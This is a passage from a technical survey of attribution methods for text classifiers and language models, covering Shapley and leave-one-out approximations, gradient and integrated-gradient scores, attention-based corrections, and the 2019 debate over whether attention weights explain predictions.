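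They also tried a version that needs less computation. It calculates Shapley values inside a small window that slides along the text, leaving everything outside the window in place. A window of one word is leave-one-out, and a window as long as the text gives full Shapley values. On prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for the likely disease, a window of three tracked the full Shapley values more consistently than leave-one-out did. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms, while the full calculation's running time grew exponentially. A window cannot fully capture an interaction between distant words, because it never hides both of them together.

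Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply substitution to these models. Their score for a prompt token is the logarithm of the reply's probability given the full prompt divided by its average probability over possible substitutes for that token. Kim and colleagues use the same average, but here the language model being explained also supplies the substitutes' probabilities. Because that model predicts each token only from those before it, they use Bayes' rule to account for the later words of the prompt. This avoids distortion from a second model, but a word that the rest of the prompt makes certain will still score close to zero.

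Even leave-one-out requires a lot of computation for long prompts, because the amount grows with every token. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that this growth is avoidable under one assumption. Instead of deleting tokens, they give each one a variable that runs from 0, fully present, to 1, fully hidden from the attention layers. The model's output is then a smooth function of these variables, and a Taylor series expresses it as a sum of first-order, second-order and higher terms. One backward pass through the network gives the first-order terms for all tokens at once. The algorithm estimates the higher terms from derivatives in random directions, and does the computation directly for the few tokens whose estimates are likely to be poor.

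The assumption, which they call stability, is that the higher terms shrink quickly enough. To estimate every leave-one-out value within an error of ε, the algorithm then needs a number of calls proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

which does not depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. Each call costs more than an ordinary one, since it includes higher derivatives, and it requires access to the inside of the model. The experiment is small, with twelve short passages and Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. One passage contained the answer to the question, and Liaw and colleagues computed its value exactly. For the rest, the estimated size of the terms fell over the first four orders, as the assumption requires. With only twelve passages, they note, computing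 every value directly may be faster.

Calculating the scores with less compute does not change what they mean. If a prompt contains the same fact in two places, the exact leave-one-out value of each mention is close to zero, so an accurate estimate will be too.

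## Gradients: from the plain gradient to integrated gradients

Unlike perturbation methods, gradient methods need access to the classifier's internals, but they take much less computation. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all tokens in a single backward pass, however long the text is.

### The plain gradient

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token i. The gradient of the class score f with respect to that embedding is

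$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

and for a small change δ in the embedding,

$$f(e_i + \delta) \approx f(e_i) + g_i \cdot \delta$$

The gradient therefore measures local sensitivity, or how steeply the class score changes near the current text. Removing a word is a large change, so the gradient may approximate its effect poorly.

The gradient has as many entries as the embedding, while a heat-map needs one number per token. Researchers use several ways to reduce the vector. Take a token with the two-number embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (3, −3):

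| Reduction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | \|3\| + \|−3\| | 6 |
| L2 norm | √(9 + 9) | 4.2 |
| Mean | (3 − 3) / 2 | 0 |
| Dot product with the embedding | 3·1 − 3·2 | −3 |

To first order, the L2 norm is the largest change in the class score that a step of length 1 could cause, and the L1 norm is the largest change if every coordinate can move by up to 1. Neither has a sign, because each step that raises the class score has an opposite step that lowers it. A word that supports the label can therefore get the same importance score as one that opposes it, which is a serious problem in sentiment classification.

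The mean has a sign, but it describes the effect of adding the same small amount to every coordinate, which has no meaning for a word. Large positive and negative entries also cancel. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate in every embedding, along with the sign of the weights applied to it, leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged but changes the gradient in the example to (3, 3) and its mean from 0 to 3. The other three scores do not change.

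The dot product, usually called gradient times input, estimates f(e) − f(0), the effect of having this embedding instead of a vector of zeros. Its sign indicates whether the word raises or lowers the class score, so the −3 indicates that the word lowers it. But the dot product ignores sensitivity in every direction except the one between the embedding and zero.

The choice varies from paper to paper. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists the sum, the dot product and the sum of squares, which ranks words in the same order as the L2 norm. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that earlier studies used either the mean or the L2 norm. It also compares gradients of the top class's score with gradients of the training loss.

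Another choice is whether to take the gradient of the logit or of the probability. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) counts six versions of the plain gradient, three reductions for each output. It states that nobody had measured how the choice of output affects the results, although *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) had included both outputs among its eight gradient methods.

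For a classifier with two labels and a single logit z, the effect is easy to work out. The probability p has the gradient

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so tokens get much smaller scores when the classifier is confident than when it is undecided. The factor is the same for every token in a text, so it does not change their ranking. With three or more labels, the ranking can change, because the gradient of one label's probability also depends on the logits of the other labels.

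### Saturation

Even a well-chosen reduction cannot help if the gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. This flattening is called saturation. Leave-one-out would handle the example correctly, because it compares the two ends directly and gets 1.

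The "either suffices" rule saturates in a way that makes leave-one-out fail too. Let a and b measure how present "superb" and "brilliant" are, from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 means a word is half present. The class score is 2(a + b − ab), and its slope with respect to a is 2(1 − b). When "brilliant" is fully present, b is 1 and the slope for "superb" is zero at every value of a, so even removing "superb" entirely does not change the score. The slope is above zero only when b is below 1, so a method has to weaken both words together to detect it.

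### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, fade all words together. The method starts from a baseline x′ and moves every embedding in a straight line to its actual value in x, adding up gradients on the way. Let α run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. The total change in the class score is the integral of its rate of change along the line, and the chain rule splits that rate into one term per coordinate:

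$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 \sum_k (x_k - x'_k)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

The integrated gradient of coordinate k is its own term in this sum:

$$\text{IG}_k = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

A token's score is the sum of the attributions over the coordinates of its embedding. The scores of all tokens then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Taking a norm instead would break completeness, so the sum is the only natural way to reduce the vector to a single score here.

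In the one-variable example, completeness forces a score of 1, because the path passes through the stretch where the function still rises.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the right total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), and if they do not, more points are needed. For "either suffices", Sundararajan and colleagues' formula with 20 points gives each word 0.95 instead of 1, which is 5% too low. This happens because the gradient falls steadily along the line and the formula takes it at the end of each interval, where it is lowest. Taking it at the midpoints would give 1.

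Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that predicts what kind of answer a question needs. The scores highlighted sensible triggers, such as "how many" for questions that need a number. They also showed that in the question "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the classifier treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### Choosing the baseline

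Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has a class score near zero, so that the word scores add up to roughly the input's class score. For text they use zero embeddings. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents the limit of unimportance, though no real text consists of zero vectors.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues against the similar habit of using the padding token as the baseline. Training never adjusts this token's embedding, so it could by chance lie close to that of a meaningful word. Because the formula multiplies by x − x′, such a word would get a score near zero even if the classifier relied on it. Enguehard recommends the mask token, which is trained to stand in for any word, and reports that it greatly improved integrated gradients in deletion tests on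 film reviews.

Sarpong and Commey list further baselines, including the average input, random samples from the training data and a paraphrase of the sentence. With a paraphrase as the baseline, the scores explain the difference between the two wordings, so a word common to both gets zero if it stays in the same position and its input embedding is unchanged.

### The four rules

Both gradient methods apply directly to the four two-word rules when the variables run from 0 to 1. The text is the point (1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), and the points on the straight line between them are (α, α). Each "embedding" is the single number 1, so gradient times input equals the plain gradient.

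| Rule | Class score | Gradient at the text | Gradient along the line | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + b | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Both needed | 2ab | (2, 2) | (2α, 2α) | (1, 1) |
| Either suffices | 2(a + b − ab) | (0, 0) | (2 − 2α, 2 − 2α) | (1, 1) |
| Negation ("not", "good") | 2g − 4ng | (−4, −2) | (−4α, 2 − 4α) | (−2, 0) |

The plain gradient gives exactly the leave-one-out scores, and integrated gradients give exactly the Shapley values. The gradient methods therefore have the same faults. The plain gradient gives redundant compliments a score of zero, and integrated gradients give the first three rules identical scores. The table also shows why "good" scores zero under integrated gradients. Its gradient is 2 at the baseline, where "not" is absent, falls to 0 halfway and reaches −2 at the full text. Taking a norm would be worse, since the plain gradient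 for "not good" would become (4, 2) and both words would look as if they might support the label.

In the "either suffices" case, three quarters of each word's score comes from the first half of the line, where both words are less than half present. The more redundant evidence a text contains, the more integrated gradients depend on inputs that barely resemble that text.

### Why the scores match, and when they stop matching

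All four rules are multilinear, meaning that the class score is a straight line in each variable when the others are held fixed. The slope of that line is constant and equals the change in the score over an interval of length 1. The gradient for "not" at the full text is therefore f(both) − f("good" only), which is the leave-one-out score.

The match with Shapley values follows from a theorem by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates. At the point where every variable equals t, the slope for word i is

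$$\sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

This is the average effect of adding word i to a text in which each other word is present with probability t. Integrating over t from 0 to 1 turns each coefficient into

$$\int_0^1 t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\,dt = \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}$$

which is the weight in the Shapley formula. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves the same equivalence in the language of economics, where integrated gradients had long existed as a way to share costs, the Aumann–Shapley method.

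Networks are not multilinear in general, so both matches can fail. For example, 2ab³ and 2ab agree on all four combinations of present and absent words, so every perturbation method gives them the same scores. But the gradient at the full text is (2, 6) for 2ab³ and (2, 2) for 2ab, and the integrated gradients are (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 1). The second word's higher scores under 2ab³ reflect only how the function behaves when that word is partly present.

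Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assign it the whole output of 1. Shapley values, which switch the variables one at a time, give each variable 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective.

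Sundararajan et al. (2017) justify the straight line by arguing that no other single path always gives equal scores to variables that play identical roles. Shapley values also treat such variables alike, but they average over many paths. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's claims that the method is unique. They prove four new characterisations, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in a given class that satisfies a particular set of properties. These proofs establish which properties the method has, but not whether a classifier's behaviour between two words should count.

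### Points that correspond to no text

Half-present words are harmless in a toy rule, but a real classifier was never trained on them. The vector halfway between the padding token and "good" matches no word in the vocabulary, and at α = 0.5 every word in the sentence is such a mixture.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that passes close to real words. Starting from the original word, the algorithm works back towards the baseline:

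1. Collect the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. For each neighbour, adjust any coordinates that do not lie between those of the latest point on the path (at first, the original word) and the baseline.
3. In the "greedy" version, choose the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and use its adjusted vector as the next point.
4. Repeat from the chosen neighbour.

The adjustment in step 2 keeps every coordinate moving in one direction, which Sanyal and Ren say the numerical sum requires. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead places evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for the word nearest each point, so that the steps stay more regular.

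Sanyal and Ren tested their method on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three sets of film reviews. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. Comprehensiveness after removing the top 20% of words rose from 0.248 to 0.310. They report that their method outperformed integrated gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

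That advantage depended on the padding baseline. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness in all nine combinations, for example 0.445 against 0.384 for DistilBERT on SST-2. A better baseline apparently mattered more than a path near real words. Sanyal and Ren's path also keeps only individual words realistic, so moving every word in a sentence to a neighbour can produce a string of real words with a different meaning or none.

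Enguehard's own solution, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. It had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations. But by completeness, the integral for each word equals

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

which is the leave-one-out score with a mask baseline. Enguehard states this equation as a property of the method. The final step divides all scores by a common norm, which does not affect their order. So apart from numerical error, the method ranks words exactly as leave-one-out does, and it gives redundant words the same zeros.

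The two methods differ in computation, since leave-one-out needs one ordinary model call per word and the sequential method needs a gradient at up to 50 points per word. Enguehard reports that explaining 2,000 long reviews with BERT or RoBERTa takes about five days. The sequential method's good results are best read as evidence that masking one word at a time works well on a test that also masks words.

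### How attention distorts gradients

Transformers have their own version of "either suffices". An attention layer computes a raw attention score for each position, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and averages the positions' value vectors with those weights. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe an effect they call attention self-repair, which occurs when two positions have large weights and similar values. For example, if the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the values are (1, 1, 0), the output is 1. Suppressing one of the first two raw scores moves its weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output changes only if both are suppressed.

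The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Write $s_j$ for the weight of position j, $a_j$ for its raw score and $g_j$ for the gradient of the output logit z with respect to the weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Raising $a_j$ increases one weight and lowers the others. If the positions with large weights all have the same effect on the output, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between them are zero, and the gradient through $a_j$ is nearly zero. A token can still receive a gradient through its value vector, but the score then includes almost none of its influence on where the model attends.

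A second distortion works in the opposite direction, making gradient times input too large. Raw attention scores are products of a query and a key, and the same input can affect both. With an input x = 3 and weights of 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Gradient times input gives 360, twice the change that setting the input to zero would cause. It doesn't match leave-one-out here because the product, 20x², is not linear in x. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give 180, by completeness.

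The proposed method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights so that positions with different values contribute to the sum. It halves the gradient at multiplications. It also holds the scaling factor in layer normalisation constant, because layer normalisation otherwise compensates for a weakened component by enlarging the rest.

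Edin and colleagues tested word scores on seven text-generating language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using six classification datasets for tasks such as judging film reviews, checking facts and detecting hate speech. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on BoolQ, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for gradient times input, 0.20 for integrated gradients and 0.69 for GIM. AttnLRP, an earlier method that also modifies the backward pass, reached 0.66 and beat GIM in several other settings.

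The softmax correction accounts for little of this gain. Comprehensiveness in the same setting was still 0.68 without it, compared with 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the layer-normalisation change. For one of Alibaba's Qwen models, comprehensiveness was higher without the softmax correction on five of the six datasets. The researchers found self-repair in every input, between 65 and 1,200 times on average depending on the model and dataset, but the other two distortions did more damage in these deletion tests.

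*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) also examines the softmax, in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family that includes AttnLRP. These methods pass the output back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. The paper identifies two possible sources of error at the softmax. Equal raw scores still produce nonzero weights, so some credit goes to a default unrelated to the text, and the division also relies on a first-order approximation. To isolate the effect, the paper compares AttnLRP with a variant that treats the attention weights as fixed, and evaluates both by their agreement with leave-one-out. That standard conflicts with the aim of GIM's softmax correction, which is to approximate the effect of suppressing several attention scores together. A method that credits redundant words has to disagree with leave-one-out about them,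 because leave-one-out removes only one word at a time.

### Gradient scores for generated text

Other recent work is on text generation, where the model chooses the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands. The results do not transfer directly to classifiers with a few labels.

Gradients are attractive partly because a single backward pass can cover a very long prompt. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes by small Qwen models using AttnLRP, which software can compute as a modified form of gradient times input. They explained the difference between the logit of the first wrong token and the logit of a token that would have led to a correct answer. On one benchmark of multi-step tasks, the prompts averaged 12,374 tokens. They found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, and concluded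 that the scores were informative for some of these failures but not all.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, return to the L2 norm of the plain gradient and vary the quantity they differentiate. Let y be the model's final internal vector, from which it computes the logits, and let v be a direction in that space. The score of token t is

$$\left\| v^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\|_2$$

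which takes one backward pass. They propose three directions. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises one chosen token's logit, so it is the ordinary gradient norm. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step changes the whole probability distribution most. Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, whose length governs how confident the distribution is.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. They replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the change in the correct token's log-probability, averaged over 1,000 passages. A larger drop is better. For the smallest Llama model on last-word prediction, the change was −0.26 for random tokens, −1.19 for integrated gradients, −1.28 for gradient times input, −1.30 for Semantic Scope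 and −1.32 for the other two scopes.

The best scope significantly outperformed the best of the older methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The margins were often as small as in this example, and the comparison somewhat favored the new methods because it took the best of three against the best of two older ones. Integrated gradients did best in one translation test.

For a classifier with two labels, Fisher Scope would reduce to a plain gradient norm. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, so the most sensitive direction is the one that changes this difference. The scores would be (0, 0) for "either suffices" and would have no sign for "not good".

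Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, start from the saturation problem: a first derivative can be zero where a larger change would still affect the output. They therefore add second derivatives, which measure curvature and make up a matrix called the Hessian. The score of token i is

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

M is a share based on how attention carries information from the token to the position of the prediction. S estimates curvature from the Hessian, using random vectors to avoid computing the full matrix. I is the change in the predicted distribution when the method masks the token, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both β and γ are 0.5.

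HETA did far better than nine other methods on the paper's main measures. One of these measures is Soft-NC, a graded form of comprehensiveness that perturbs tokens according to their scores. HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC in a test of long-range dependencies with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.05 for the best competitor and 1.87 for integrated gradients.

Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 passages, each joining an irrelevant story to a science text that contains the answer to a question. They scored each method by the share of its scores on relevant science tokens minus the share on the story. With GPT-J, HETA reached 4.80 and integrated gradients −0.34. Shares that sum to 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so the published values must be on some other scale, and only the ranking is easy to interpret.

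The printed formula for S, the second-derivative term, measures only how a token's gradient responds to changes in that token's own embedding. It omits the mixed derivatives, which describe how a change in one token alters the gradient of another. In all four rules, the mixed derivative is the interaction between the words, while the second derivative of the class score with respect to a single word is zero. HETA uses log-probabilities, which add some curvature, but only where the slope is not zero. For "either suffices", the slope is zero at the full text and masking one word changes nothing, so S and I are both zero and HETA gives the two words (0, 0). Integrated Hessians, a method that scores pairs of words, does use the mixed derivatives.

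## Attention weights as explanations

A transformer computes its attention weights as it classifies a text, so obtaining them takes neither the thousands of extra model calls that LIME needs nor the backward pass that gradients need. The weights are also easy to read, since they are positive numbers, one per token, that sum to 1. Many researchers therefore displayed them as explanations, until a dispute arose in 2019 over whether they explain anything.

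### From queries and keys to one weight per token

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analyse a text classifier that has a single attention layer and is small enough to follow step by step. Learned matrices turn the embedding $e_t$ of each token t into three vectors, called the query, key and value.

$$q = W_q e_{\text{cls}}, \qquad k_t = W_k e_t, \qquad v_t = W_v e_t$$

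The query q belongs to the position that collects the information, here a special classification token at the start of the text. The key $k_t$ determines how well token t matches the query, and the value $v_t$ is what the token contributes to the result. The match is a raw score, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of their length d:

$$r_t = \frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{r_t}}{\sum_u e^{r_u}}$$

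The second formula is the softmax, which turns raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer outputs the weighted average of the values, $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, and a final row of learned weights, $W_\ell$, converts this vector into the class score.

Transformers run several such calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Every token has its own query, so each head produces a square table of weights with one row per query. To explain a classification, researchers usually take the classification token's row, because the label depends on that token's final vector. They then combine the heads by taking the average or maximum weight for each token.

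Whether attention weights are combined across heads by averaging or by taking the maximum can reverse the word ranking. Suppose one head gives three words the weights (0.6, 0.4, 0) and another gives them (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle word ranks first by average (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) but last by maximum (0.6, 0.4, 0.6).

### A share in a mixture

For a single head, the role of the weights becomes clear if we apply the final layer to each value separately. Let $u_t = W_\ell v_t$, which is the class score the classifier would output if token t had all the weight. Then

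$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t u_t$$

The class score is a weighted average of the tokens' own scores. An attention heat-map shows the shares, $\alpha_t$, but not the quantities in the mixture, $u_t$. Here is an invented example with three words:

| Word | Attention weight | Own score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| fun | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| dull | 0.2 | −4 | −0.8 |

The class score is −0.2, so the label is negative. The negative score comes from "dull", which has the least attention, while "film" has the most attention and contributes nothing to the score.

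Softmax attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word supports or opposes the label. In a sentiment classification example from Lopardo and colleagues, all the methods rate "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input mark its contribution as negative. The attention weights also rank "popular" as the most important word, while LIME and all the gradient scores rank another word above it.

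The formula for attention weights does not refer to any label, so raw attention gives each token the same score whichever label is being explained. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) tested whether attribution methods rank tokens differently when explaining a different label for the same text. For raw attention, the rank correlation between the two explanations was therefore 1.00 on all four datasets.

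### The 2019 dispute: correlations

The dispute began with classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. These networks read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per position. A single attention layer averaged those vectors before the final layer. The weighted-average formula still applies, but $u_t$ now depends on the whole text, not just on word t.

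Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

To test the first property, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. They also trained a simpler network that processes each word on its own before the attention layer. The ranges below cover the two predicted classes.

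| Dataset | Gradients, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradients, word-by-word network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes on anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

The last column shows that attention agrees fairly well with gradients when each vector describes a single word, but less well when the vectors contain context. Jain and Wallace suggest that this is because the weight on a position then no longer applies to the word there alone.

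They acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth. For instance, leave-one-out scores redundant compliments at zero, so scores that differ from it are sometimes right. They also concede that irrelevant words may add noise to the correlation. But the same noise should affect the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average.

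### The 2019 dispute: alternative weights

For the second property, Jain and Wallace kept a trained network's vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output probabilities by no more than 0.01 in text classification. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. On many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum.

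"Attention is not Explanation" uses as its main example a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive and attends mostly to "waste". A search for alternative attention weights found a set that emphasises "was" instead and leaves the probability at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006.

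This can happen because any set of weights gives nearly the same weighted average when every position has nearly the same score $u_t$. A recurrent network can make the scores similar by spreading the signal from "waste" across the vectors of the whole sentence. The predictions were harder to manipulate when the network identified a patient as diabetic, which Jain and Wallace attribute to a few words that strongly indicate the diagnosis.

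The threshold also makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. A change of 0.01 in probability is small near 0.5, but moving from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the probability and raises the logit by 0.7. Alternative weights could therefore change the logit of a confident prediction considerably and still count as equivalent.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the more modest claim that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Most of their results come from networks that combine words into sentence vectors and then attend to the sentences.

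Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, removing one sentence often changed the output about as much as removing the other. In about 84% to 90% of the test texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because any one of several sentences can be enough to identify the topic, which is the "either suffices" rule applied to sentences.

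They then removed vectors one after another until the label changed, and counted a ranking as better if it needed fewer removals. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. For every network that used context, the number of texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number on which the attention ranking did. The weighted average would lead us to expect this, since the derivative of $\sum_t \alpha_t u_t$ with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $u_t$, which the weights leave out.

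The amount of context the networks mixed in again made a large difference. Some recurrent networks kept their original label until nearly all the vectors had been removed. Networks that mixed only neighbouring words changed it much sooner, and those without any mixing changed it sooner still. In the networks without mixing, attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

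Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights using parameters trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, and never showed that any trained network would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and many different weightings of those tokens can give the same output.

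"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrains the network. If performance hardly changes, the task does not need attention and is of little use for testing whether attention explains predictions. F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. The paper drops both of its news datasets from the remaining tests.

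The second test retrains the network from eight random starting points to measure how much attention weights normally vary. They were surprisingly stable on SST, but for patients without diabetes they varied widely between runs. This variation makes the extreme alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable.

In the third test, a simple network that sees each word without its context receives a fixed set of weights from elsewhere:

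| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights are not arbitrary and do identify words that are useful for the task. But this does not show that the recurrent network relied on those words for a particular prediction, as faithfulness requires.

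The adversarial network in the last row comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the first network's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Its loss function for each text was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two networks' predictions, the second measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets the balance between the two. On all four datasets they found a network that performed as well as the original, with predictions that differed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average and attention weights that diverged by 0.41 to 0.51. On most datasets, though, pushing the weights further apart changed the predictions more than the text-by-text search had suggested.

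Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on the kind of explanation one wants. They think that attention can provide plausible explanations, but that the adversarial networks should worry anyone looking for a single faithful one. The adversarial result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it shows that two networks can make the same predictions with different weights, and two networks that work differently should have different explanations.

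The reply therefore answers the claim that attention weights are meaningless, but does not rebut the correlations or the zeroing experiments. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should prefer attention to gradient and perturbation methods. It notes that the people in this debate wanted faithful importance scores for input words, which those methods are designed to provide.

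### Attention rollout

Each layer of a transformer mixes context into the vector at each position, so the last layer's attention weights apply to mixtures of many tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input.

Rollout first averages the heads of each layer into one table of weights, W. Each layer also adds its input to its output, through what is called a residual connection, so a position partly keeps its old contents. Rollout represents this by mixing W equally with the identity matrix I, and then multiplies the layers together:

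$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

The classification token's row of R gives one score per input token. The multiplication adds up the strengths of all paths through the layers, where a path's strength is the product of its attention weights.

Suppose a two-layer classifier reads "not good". In the first layer, "good" takes 0.8 of its attention from "not" and 0.2 from itself, while the other positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.1 of its attention to the position of "not" and 0.9 to the position of "good". Accounting for the residual connections halves these last two weights to 0.05 and 0.45, and the position of "good" becomes a mixture of 0.4 "not" and 0.6 "good". The rollout scores are therefore 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.23 for "not" and 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 for "good", and the remaining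 0.50 stays with the classification token. Rollout scores the two words almost equally, whereas raw attention in the last layer gives "good" nine times the weight of "not".

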